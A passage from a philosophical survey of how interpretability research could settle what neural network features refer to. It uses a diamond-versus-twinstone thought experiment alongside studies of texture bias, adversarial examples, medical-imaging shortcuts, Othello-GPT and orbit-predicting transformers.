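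Of the 10,632 country features with enough usable contexts, only 25 changed the scores in one consistent direction. Between 14 and 36 per cent, depending on the autoencoder, had effects more or less confined to a few directions. Three of the 239 features selected for the prompt-dependent tasks had a consistent direction. Yet many of these features clearly affected performance. In one task, removing nine of them together reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

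A feature that helps copy a word will promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. If its content were whatever it promotes, its content would change from prompt to prompt even though its function stays the same. So an intervention in one context is poor evidence about a feature's content, and a theory based on use needs a criterion for which uses determine content.

### Automatic labels

Researchers usually use a language model to describe features because there are millions of them. The model reads passages in which a feature is strongly active and proposes what they have in common. A second model is then scored on how well it can use that description to predict which other passages activate the feature. A good score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but the test doesn't examine whether the model being studied uses the information the feature carries.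 Joshi and colleagues note that such scores can be high even when the "features" have a random structure.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets experts check these labels and applied it to 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Three language models each described every feature. Each description was scored on whether it can be used to pick out the right words within a passage, whether it can be used to pick out the right passages, and how closely it resembles those passages in meaning. Three experts took part in the case study.

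Kim and colleagues distinguish failures of the autoencoder from failures of the describing model. An autoencoder may split one concept between two features without a clear boundary, or produce a feature that is active on passages with nothing in common. As an example of a pair that needs checking, they give two features that both respond to words beginning with "sta". A describing model may overlook a spelling pattern, topic or tone that the passages share. A single low score could result from any of these failures. Kim and colleagues treat agreement among the three descriptions as a sign of reliability, but accept that the models may share biases.

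Agreement among models would not help with the stones. Three models that saw photographs of diamonds would probably all write "diamonds". That description would predict the feature's response to more diamonds and to dull pebbles very well, but "clear, sparkling stones" would predict it equally well. None of Kim and colleagues' categories covers this problem, because neither description leaves out a pattern in the examples. The descriptions differ in how they apply to a twinstone, and the examples include no twinstones.

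Labels are easiest to check when the feature responds to a single word, because the word is in the text. In GPT-2 Small, Cho and colleagues found that the automatic description included the feature's top word for 64 per cent of single-word features, compared with 8 per cent for other features. The 64 per cent isn't an accuracy rate, since a description can be right without quoting the word. Either way, someone can compare the description with the text, whereas checking for a carbon lattice would require examining the stone.

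### The limit set by internal twins

Some of these difficulties might disappear with better methods, but one would not. Let θ be a network's parameters, *A* its activations and *X* the numbers it receives as input. Any method that uses only these is a function *M*(θ, *A*, *X*), whose output is a claim about what a category refers to. The diamond-trained and twinstone-trained networks have the same θ, the same *A* and the same *X*, so

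*M*(diamond-trained network) = *M*(twinstone-trained network)

If externalism is true and the categories have different referents, then *M* gives at least one wrong answer. This holds however sophisticated *M* is, because the argument doesn't depend on how *M* works. A method that involves random choices may give different answers on different runs, but its chance of giving each answer is the same for both networks.

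The argument applies only if the two categories have different referents. If both refer to the look, or to nothing, *M* could be right about both. Even if the referents differ, methods could still identify narrow content, which the twins must share, and *M* could be right about one of the networks. A researcher who calls every such feature "diamond" would be right about the diamond-trained network, but couldn't tell from θ, *A* and *X* that this was the network in question.

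A better instrument for examining networks could not tell the stone networks apart, because the networks are identical and only the stones differ. Joshi and colleagues offer a useful comparison with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Someone who can only look at the filings, weigh them and pick them up cannot distinguish them, but someone with a magnet can, because the filings themselves differ.

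Strictly speaking, most probes in use are not methods of this limited kind, because researchers add labels from outside the model. A chemist in diamond country would label the stones "diamond", while a chemist in twinstone country would label them "twinstone". Their probes would have the same *w* and *b*, and their names would differ only because of the chemists. Automatic labelling also adds outside information, which comes from the text the describing model learned from. A describing model trained on text from diamond country would presumably write "diamond" for both features.

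### Adding the training data and the surroundings

Interpreters could overcome this limit by adding facts about the environment, the first option Chalmers offers. For the stone networks, the training data alone would not be enough, because both teams' files contain the same pixels, grams and labels. A complete log of how training adjusted each parameter would also be the same for both. An interpreter would need to know where the data came from, such as which stones were in front of the camera and how the engineers decided on the labels.

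If the method also takes such facts, *E*, as input, it becomes *M*(θ, *A*, *X*, *E*). The twins differ in *E*, so the method can give different answers for them, and the limit no longer applies. But an interpreter still needs a theory of reference to decide which facts in *E* matter.

The causal, functional and deployment views differ on which facts determine a category's referent, so interpreters with the same complete records could disagree about what it refers to. Internal evidence is still relevant, because an internalist could use interventions to find out whether a network works like the detector or has a variable for an underlying kind.

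### A crossed test and its two readings

Researchers can learn more if they vary appearance and kind independently. In an invented example, they test the diamond feature of a new stone sorter on 400 stones, 100 for each combination of being a diamond or not and having the usual diamond look or not. The diamonds without the usual look might be rough or coated. The lookalikes are imperfect, so their photographs and weights can differ slightly from those of diamonds. The table shows how often the feature is active.

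| | Looks like diamond | Doesn't look like diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 97% | 12% |
| Not diamond | 95% | 3% |

Comparing the columns gives the effect of appearance. The look raises the rate by 85 points among diamonds and by 92 among other stones, for an average of 88.5. Comparing the rows gives the effect of kind. Being a diamond raises the rate by 2 points among stones with the look and by 9 among stones without it, for an average of 5.5. With 100 stones in each cell, the standard error of the 5.5-point average is about 2.3 points, so the effect of kind is probably real but small. It may arise because some rough diamonds still sparkle slightly.

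The result clearly shows what the feature responds to, but its content can still be read in two ways. If the feature is about the appearance, it is nearly always correct, with only 23 mistakes in 400 stones (inactive for 8 with that appearance and active for 15 without it). If it is about diamond, it makes 189 mistakes, because it is inactive for 91 diamonds and active for 98 other stones.

The number of mistakes under each reading depends heavily on how many stones of each type the researchers included. In a pile of 10,000 stones with 50 lookalikes, 50 diamonds without the look, and the rest divided equally between ordinary diamonds and ordinary other stones, the same feature would be correct for about 96.9 per cent of the stones if it were about appearance and 96.1 per cent if it were about diamond. Fewer mistakes would be a good reason to prefer the appearance reading only if the theory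 of content made accuracy on the test stones decisive. Millikan's theory does not, since it allows an animal's alarm to be about predators even if most alarms are false.

How the network uses the feature gives some further evidence about what it refers to. If the network uses it only to set the camera's exposure, there is little reason to interpret it as referring to diamond. If the network uses it to predict heat conduction, hardness and the result of a carbon test, that interpretation explains why these predictions belong together. But a state can be useful for predicting one thing while being about another. A person who sees dark clouds may predict rain, but they are still seeing clouds. The network could likewise represent a diamond-like appearance and infer the other properties from it.

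A correction is more informative, as it was with the detector and the latent-variable sorter. Suppose the network can also receive a chemist's report that one of the lookalikes contains no carbon. If the feature switches off, that favours the diamond reading. If it stays active and the network still outputs "diamond", that favours the appearance reading. If it stays active but the output changes to "not diamond", the feature probably marks the look, and some other state combines the look with the report. An opponent can still say that a feature that switches off is about "having the look without a bad report". That description fits this one test, but it would have to get longer with each new kind of evidence the network learned to use.

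Retraining is weaker evidence about a feature's referent than it may seem, because it moves the network towards the labels it receives, whatever the feature was about before. Suppose the engineers relabel the lookalikes "not diamond", continue training, and find that the feature is now active on only 10 per cent of them. This doesn't show that the network has learned to correct its mistakes about diamonds, since relabelling the rough diamonds instead would have pushed it towards the look. Retraining might even give the feature a new referent. Corrections that the engineers made during the original training are different, because on a functional theory they help to explain why the feature exists.

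All of this evidence depends on imperfect lookalikes, or on a further input that separates them from diamonds. No such test exists for a perfect lookalike. A twinstone and a diamond with the same photograph and weight produce the same activations, so the effect of kind among matched stones is exactly zero, whether the feature is about diamond or about the look. Researchers know this result before they run the test, so it can't favour either reading. A chemist's report would separate the two stones, but the network would then receive different inputs.

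## What models respond to when appearance and underlying kind are separated

The crossed test of the stone sorter varied a stone's look independently of its mineral. Researchers have run similar tests on real networks that recognise animals and diseases, and the results show fairly clearly which signs the networks used. It is harder to tell whether the networks were wrong to use them, partly because some of the experiments only put two surface signs in conflict.

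### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested whether image networks recognise objects by their shape or by their texture, meaning the fine, repeating pattern of a surface such as fur. They used a program that repaints one picture with the texture of another to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Human volunteers and four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, sorted the images into 16 categories. All four networks had classified the original pictures correctly, so the results could not be explained by a network failing to recognise an ordinary cat or a patch of elephant skin.

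Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. Of the networks, AlexNet chose it 42.9 per cent of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither. There were a substantial number of those, because many images were hard for both people and networks.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which kept most of the outlines but made texture useless as a guide to the label. A ResNet-50 network trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81 per cent of the time instead of 22, so its preference depended heavily on the training pictures. Another of their tests suggests why ordinary photographs encourage the use of texture. A network that could examine only 9-by-9-pixel patches still had the right label among its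 top five guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The same design managed only 10 per cent when trained and tested on the repainted ones. Small patches of texture were enough for most of the ordinary task, so a network could do well without learning shapes.

These figures describe networks from 2018 and earlier, not the vision models of 2026. They also compare two surface features, since neither an animal's outline nor its fur is its hidden structure. The image with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin doesn't show a real animal whose kind would make one label correct. Geirhos and colleagues told the volunteers that there was no right or wrong answer, and there was none for the networks either.

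The two versions of ResNet-50 are more useful for thinking about reference, because they learned from pictures of the same cats, with the same labels, but came to rely on different signs. On the causal theory, both "cat" categories refer to cats, and the networks differ only in how they recognise them. If a category instead refers to whatever sign triggers it, one network's category refers mostly to fur and the other's mostly to outlines. The causal theory's description seems more natural, because people can recognise cats in different ways and still mean the same animal. An internalist can answer that those people all believe that something underlies a cat's appearance, and that the networks may have nothing like that belief.

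### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network misclassify it. The philosopher Buckner (2020) discusses a well-known photograph of a panda in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. After researchers added a faint pattern that people can't see, a network classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Many researchers assumed that such networks had learned random quirks of their training pictures.

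Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that many of these alterations exploit patterns that really do predict the labels. Here a "feature" is a function *f* that assigns a number to each image *x*, and not a direction in a network's activations. If the label *y* is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, a feature is useful when the average of

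*y* · *f*(*x*)

is above zero. It is also robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to each image. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust.

Suppose a stone's sparkle correctly indicates whether it is a diamond 85 per cent of the time, and a faint pattern of pixels in its photograph does so 90 per cent of the time. If a correct indication counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the sparkle averages 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 and the pattern averages 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. If an attacker can change the pattern in any photograph without affecting the sparkle, the pattern's average can fall to −1, while the sparkle's stays at 0.70. But ordinary training only rewards accuracy on unaltered photographs, so it doesn't favour the sparkle.

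To test their explanation, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph very slightly until an ordinary network put it in a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. In one version they chose the wrong class by a fixed rule, so every dog might become a "cat". To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on this set alone, then tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

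When Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong classes by a fixed rule, the new network was right 43.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for training on the original photographs. When they chose the wrong classes at random, the score was 63.3 per cent. Under the fixed rule, a network that had learned only from the visible animals would have called ordinary dogs "cat" and scored close to zero. The invisible patterns must therefore also occur in ordinary photographs and predict their labels. The scores don't show how much an ordinary network's success depends on these patterns.

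*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the name "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that don't directly use predictive patterns, and attributes them to blind spots in one network's parameters. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides predictive patterns that look meaningless alone into those entangled with patterns people recognise and those that are artefacts of the dataset. For example, a strange pattern might be part of the fine structure of fur, or it might come from how someone collected the pictures.

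The network trained on mislabelled dogs is an awkward case for the view that training examples fix reference. Every training picture labelled "cat" showed a dog. If the category refers to the kind of animal most of those pictures show, it refers to dogs, and the network is wrong whenever it calls an ordinary cat "cat", even though the test counts that answer as correct. A causal theorist can reply that the category was shaped by the invisible pattern, which came from an ordinary network that had learned it from photographs of cats. This reply depends on Evans's idea of a dominant source, because the rule about what most samples share gives the wrong animal.

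### Artefacts and unfamiliar properties

Buckner thinks researchers have been too quick to divide patterns into signal, which reflects the world, and noise, which is random. He adds a third possibility, the artefact, which can be useful for prediction but is partly a product of how a system processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph gives information about a lamp's position and brightness, but the flare's appearance depends as much on the lens as on the lamp. Buckner also describes cycling through a German forest where the flickering light regularly gave him a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance of vision. He had auras nowhere else during his time in Germany, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was in the forest, even though it wasn't a property of the forest.

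A pattern that people can't recognise may also be real. Many animals have an extra type of colour-detecting cell, so plumage that looks dull to most people may be striking to another bird. Buckner therefore wants researchers to develop a theory of artefacts before they decide which of a network's patterns to trust.

He suggests that they sort the patterns into types and find out which design choices produce each type. They could also check whether very different networks find the same pattern in the same data, although they need to know which differences between networks matter. Agreement wouldn't rule out an artefact of the data, since all the networks would have learned from the same data.

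Intervention is the most relevant test for hidden structure. Taking medicine for the aura would not change the forest. Buckner contrasts this with protein folding, where the AlphaFold network beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Later work suggested that networks may make such predictions using complicated "interaction fingerprints" spread along the whole protein chain. Buckner argues that if scientists could use these fingerprints to produce a chosen fold, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprints are not mere artefacts.

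The diamond lattice passes this test easily. Turning a diamond into graphite by heating it without air changes its hardness and clarity, while recutting it changes its sparkle but not its hardness. This shows that the lattice is real and explains other properties, but not that a stone sorter's category is about the lattice. Calling something an artefact doesn't settle what a category or network state is about either. A photographer can use a flare to locate a lamp, and a network state that responds to flares might also be about lamps. Buckner accepts that what counts as an artefact depends on the purpose of an investigation, as with the hundreds of lens flares that the director J. J. Abrams deliberately included in a *Star Trek* film.

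Buckner also describes an experiment by Zhou and Firestone, who showed people images that fool networks and asked them to guess which labels the networks had chosen. For most images, people guessed correctly at rates well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggested that the networks capture how things look to people but can't distinguish what something looks like from what it is. That would make them similar to the stone detector. The philosopher Boge (2024) replies in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that these images are a selected group, and that many other adversarial examples don't match human perception like this.

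### Shortcuts in medical images

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives the example of a network that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Shortcuts matter more in medicine, because a network that does well on one hospital's records might do badly on another's.

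Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied how well pneumonia detectors work outside the hospitals whose X-rays they were trained on. Using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, they trained networks on different combinations of sites, tested them at outside sites, and found that performance varied.

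In an invented example, a network is used to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals. The first specialises in chest infections, and 700 of its 1,000 X-rays come from patients with pneumonia. At the second, only 20 of 1,000 do. The first hospital's machine prints a marker in the corner of each image, and the network outputs "pneumonia" whenever the marker is present and only then. It is right about 700 X-rays from the first hospital and 980 from the second, or 84 per cent overall. But it gives every patient at the same hospital the same answer, so it can't help a doctor at either one. At a third hospital, where no machine prints the marker, it would never output "pneumonia".

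This differs from sorting stones by their look, because a diamond's lattice causes its sparkle, but a patient's pneumonia doesn't cause the marker, which also appears on healthy patients' X-rays. The marker helped during training because one hospital admitted more patients with pneumonia, but whether a particular patient has the disease has no effect on the network's answer about that patient. The functional theories therefore give less support to the claim that the category refers to pneumonia.

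The category would still refer to pneumonia under a causal theory based only on the samples, since most patients whose X-rays had that label had the disease. Under that theory, the network makes 320 mistakes. Cappelen and Dever's version is more cautious because they assume that SmartCredit detects high risk. The marker-reading network hardly detects pneumonia, so their argument doesn't clearly apply to it.

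Researchers sometimes know what a network predicts without knowing which sign it uses. For example, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* reports that the networks in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) could recognise patients' racial identity very accurately from chest X-rays and other scans, which nobody had known was possible.

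*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found a different result with echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart). Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and didn't carry over well to other institutions. Further experiments suggested that the networks predicted race indirectly, through other characteristics that large studies have found to differ between racial groups. This may not explain the X-ray results, since an X-ray contains different information from a heart video.

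Racial categories are imprecise, and a network's accurate prediction of them from an unidentified sign is no reason to think that the people in each category share a hidden structure, the way diamonds share a lattice. If the networks' categories refer to anything, the best candidate is the social classification that supplied the labels. A network could find one reliable bodily sign of that classification, or several unrelated ones, without discovering a biological kind behind it.

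### Success without a human concept

Boge names his problem after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its trainer, much as a network can rely on a shortcut. He is more concerned about what he calls the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", in which a network succeeds by tracking something real and widespread for which scientists have no concept. Scientists could then rely on the network's predictions but could not explain them or build a theory from them.

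Boge thinks that networks develop "functional concept proxies". He doesn't claim that the network itself would have the missing concept. A proxy plays the same causal role as a concept in a certain set of tasks, but not in some task outside that set. In one image generator, researchers identified units associated with trees. As they switched off more of these units, the generator's pictures contained fewer trees. The units therefore played part of the causal role that a concept of trees would play.

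The same research found units that produced artefacts, such as greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms. Boge argues that a person would never connect beds with smudges, and that correlations between pixels explain the generator's behaviour better than concepts do. He considers the possibility that networks have concepts alien to people, but thinks this stretches the word "concept" too far. The smudges don't seem enough to show that the generator doesn't represent trees, because a system could have one state that represents trees and another that only produces smudges.

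Boge's best evidence that proxies contribute to success comes from particle physics. Chang and colleagues trained a network to pick out simulated collisions that involved a new particle. They then reweighted the data so that every value of the particle's reconstructed mass was equally common, which removed the mass as a clue. In one of their two simulations, the network's performance fell to chance. In the other, it did so only when they also removed information about the directions in which the particles scattered. The network had evidently relied on these quantities. Boge still denies that it had the physicists' concept of mass, because it had no concepts of particles or scattering to connect with it.

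Chang and colleagues knew which quantities to remove because physicists already had concepts of them. Researchers who identified a pendulum's damping inside another network likewise knew what to compare its activations with. Their task would have been much harder if the network had tracked a property that nobody had thought of.

Freiesleben agrees that networks probably learn some concepts that people don't use, and speculates that most of the useful ones are of this kind. As evidence for such concepts, he cites adversarial examples, which suggest that networks rely on predictive patterns that people ignore. Engineers can also often reuse much of a trained network for a different task. He takes this to show that the network has learned more than quirks of its first dataset, but it doesn't show whether people use the same concepts. He holds that part of a network represents a concept only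 if it is active when the concept applies, and if removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. He thinks there is little evidence that single units meet both conditions.

One study that Freiesleben criticises compared the image region that activates a unit with the region people had marked as showing, say, an aeroplane. It divided the area the two regions share by the total area they cover, and counted a match if the result was above 0.04. Two 100-pixel regions would match if they shared only 8 pixels, since 8/192 is about 0.042. Even the study's best examples scored no more than 0.30. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". Follow-up work found that removing a unit usually had little effect on overall performance and reduced performance on a class by about 8 per cent on average, although one class lost 50 per cent. Freiesleben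 concludes that networks may spread their concepts over many units.

This makes an unknown property harder to find, since it may not correspond to any single unit. It may also be missing from the list of concepts that researchers try to match. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, notes that the best match from a fixed list may be wrong for this reason. Adding to the list doesn't completely solve the problem. As he puts it, a network may detect "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where people see a plane.

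### What a category referred to before a discovery

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* also reports that networks have used knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients feel. Suppose that researchers interpret such a network and find a feature that activates when an X-ray shows a certain faint shadow. Suppose also that, years later, biologists discover that most knees with this shadow contain deposits of a previously unknown protein, which cause both the shadow and the pain. Did the feature refer to the deposits before anyone discovered them?

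The answer depends on the theory of reference:

- **Training history:** the feature referred to the deposits all along if they were the dominant source of what shaped it, but not if reference also requires someone to have intended it.
- **Inherited language:** it didn't refer to them, because nobody yet had a word for the deposits that the network could have inherited.
- **Function:** it did if the deposits explain why the feature helped to predict pain.
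- **Internal states:** it did only if the network used the feature as a variable for whatever underlies the shadow, as the latent-variable sorter would.
- **Nature's divisions:** it did if the deposits are a natural enough kind to outweigh any cases in which the feature is active without them.
- **No deeper fact:** it referred to the deposits only if someone already had a use for the feature that required them and not just the shadow.

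Suppose that one in ten knees with the shadow contains no deposits, and that an old injury causes both the shadow and the pain in these knees. After the discovery, doctors would probably call these cases false positives, which would make sense if they wanted to prescribe a drug that dissolves the deposits. But the engineers had trained the network to predict pain, and these patients were in pain. If a category refers to whatever its users needed it to detect, the feature referred to painful knees all along, and its response to the injured knees was correct too.

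## Whether models represent the hidden variables behind their data

An internalist would say that, before the deposits were discovered, the knee feature referred to them only if the network used it as a variable for whatever underlies the shadow. Researchers would have had trouble checking this at the time because they didn't know what to compare the activations with. They can avoid this problem by training models on data from a process they control, such as a board game or a simulated solar system. They then know every variable that produced the data, including those the model never receives, and can look for them in its activations.

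### A board the model never receives

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The lists contained only the names of squares, such as "A4", with no information about the board, the discs' colours or the rules, and the model was trained only to predict the next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before. Memorising games doesn't explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time.

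Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 27 to 29 per cent for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, reached an error rate of 1.7 per cent, compared with at least 25 per cent on the untrained network. Someone who saw only the linear results might have concluded that the model did not represent the board.

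*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict each disc's colour, whereas the model records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. On the same model, linear probes for "mine, yours or empty" were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with about 75 per cent for "black, white or empty".

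A little algebra explains the difference. Let *m* be +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let *t* be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. If *c* is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

*c* = *m* × *t*

No weighted sum of *m* and *t* has the same sign as their product for all four combinations of their values. A linear probe for colour could therefore fail on a model that records both perfectly, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent.

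A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe decodes. The untrained network's activations, for example, preserve some information about the moves even though the network has learned nothing. To test for use, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then checked the model's predictions against the legal moves on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues ran the same test with a simpler method, adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. The model's predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors relative to the altered board without an intervention, 0.12 with Li and colleagues' method and 0.10 with Nanda and colleagues' method. This is good evidence that the model uses its record of the board to predict moves.

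Othello-GPT also seems to have another method for predicting legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, since there are fewer empty squares and more of them are legal moves. But altering the model's internal record of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors.

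The basic finding has held up well. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that earlier work found linear representations of the board even in transformers with one layer and one attention head.

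The main dispute is about how widely a model can apply its record of the hidden variables. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Othello models on new tasks, continuing their training on 100 examples per task. Each task gave every board a random label, 0 or 1. A model that uses the board to learn the task should give the same answer for two move lists that lead to the same board. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 and one without that earlier training scored 0.708. On a similar measure of whether the models separated different boards, the trained transformer did worse, at 0.624 against 0.843.

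Vafa and colleagues found that the models tended to group boards with the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned a model to predict whole boards, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This suggests that a model may use something coarser than the variable researchers read from it. It doesn't contradict the interventions, which tested the original task of predicting moves. The probe results also leave some room for a coarser representation, because a probe that is right about 99.6 per cent of squares gets all 64 right only about 77 per cent of the time if its errors are independent.

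### Estimating a state that the data don't settle

Unlike a list of Othello moves, which determines the board completely, a stone's look and weight don't determine its mineral. A hidden Markov process is a closer comparison. It moves randomly between hidden states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state, and produces an observable output at each step.

Suppose a sorting plant receives stones one at a time from mine A or mine B, and nobody tells it which. Eighty per cent of A's stones are clear, compared with 20 per cent of B's. After each stone, the supplier switches mines with probability 0.1. The plant starts with a probability of 0.5 that the supplier is using mine A. If the first stone is clear, the probability that it came from A is

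(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Allowing for a possible switch, the probability that the next stone will come from A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If that stone is also clear, the probability that it came from A rises to about 0.92, but if it is cloudy, the probability falls to about 0.42. This running probability is a belief state. It contains everything in the history that helps predict future stones, so an ideal predictor needs no record of the past stones.

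With two hidden states, the belief state is a point on a line between 0 and 1, and with three, it is three probabilities that add up to 1, which we can draw as a point in a triangle. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on the output of a three-state process called Mess3. The ideal predictor's belief states form a fractal in the triangle. Shai and colleagues found a two-dimensional projection of the transformer's final activations that closely matched this fractal. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that researchers have also found belief-state patterns in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time.

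A match like this might show only that the network is preparing its forecast of the next observation. In the mine example, if *b* is the probability that the next stone will come from A, the probability that it will be clear is 0.2 + 0.6*b*, so anyone who knows this forecast can calculate *b*. A stronger test would use two belief states that give the same forecast for the next stone but different forecasts for later ones.

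Even then, the network would represent probabilities based on the stones it has received, not the mine itself. If it happens to receive the same sequence from A on Monday and from B on Tuesday, it has the same belief state on both days.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's explanation. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, using only the bodies' positions at regular intervals. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

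Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force for 1 per cent of the observations. It predicted the rest poorly. They had scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, so the masses cancelled out and the model needed only the sun's direction and relative distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same number of examples.

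In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict the size of the force in thousands of solar systems, then had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law. Three left out distance, including cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). The program found Newton's law every time when it was fitting the predictions of the method that received the true state.

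The five formulas show that no single simple law fits the model's force predictions. They are weaker evidence that the model contains five different laws, since a formula-searching program may also return strange formulas when the predictions are merely inaccurate. The test also measures how the model adapts to fine-tuning, not what its activations contain, so a model might represent force in a way that brief fine-tuning fails to use.

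Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the model's data was tokenized. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were as unrelated as those for distant ones. In the published model, Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover a bin's position with an R² of only about 0.86. A model that represents position this poorly can't reliably calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

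Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to make long forecasts more stable. They also varied how many past positions a model could use. Two are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

The table gives the approximate R² of the best linear probes.

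| What the probe reads | Model using 2 positions | Model using 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the short-memory model Newtonian and the long-memory model Keplerian. The Keplerian model made better long forecasts, so selecting for accuracy alone wouldn't have favoured a model that represents the force.

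These results show that the failure to find force doesn't hold for all transformers. But the evidence comes from linear probes, so it doesn't establish that either model uses the variable its probe recovers best. Force was also less hidden in this experiment. Every planet orbited a sun of the same mass at the same point, so the planet's current position alone determined its acceleration. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars' masses varied, and a model had to infer a star's mass from how its planets moved.

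Engineers can also push a model towards a physical variable. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained orbit models to predict planets' angular momentum as well as their positions. This improved the models' forecasts, even though the part that predicts angular momentum isn't used to generate them. But Christou and colleagues also found that a more accurate readout of a physical quantity doesn't necessarily improve long forecasts. Vafa and colleagues mention another approach, in which Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network that had his laws of motion built in and so had much less left to learn.

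Bad forecasts also don't prove that a model fails to represent a hidden variable. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tests video models that learned only to predict pixels, and reports that they reproduce physical laws to varying degrees. It adds that "a wrong video need not mean a missing law". For example, a model could have the right rule for how a ball falls and still get the ball's starting speed wrong.

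### How to show that something is missing

The Othello and orbit disputes suggest that before claiming a model lacks a variable, researchers should try several ways of encoding it, as Nanda and colleagues did with disc colours, and compare the trained model with an untrained one. They also need to know how often their method finds the variable when a model does represent it.

Suppose researchers deliberately train 100 networks to have a carbon state, and their method finds it in 95 of them. It also reports a carbon state in 5 of 100 networks that lack one. They then apply it to a new network, which they consider equally likely to have a carbon state or not, and find nothing. The probability that the network has one anyway is

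(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05

If the method had found only 40 of the 100 planted states, the probability would be about 0.39, and the failed search would be much weaker evidence. This calculation may still be too optimistic, because planted states are probably easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training.

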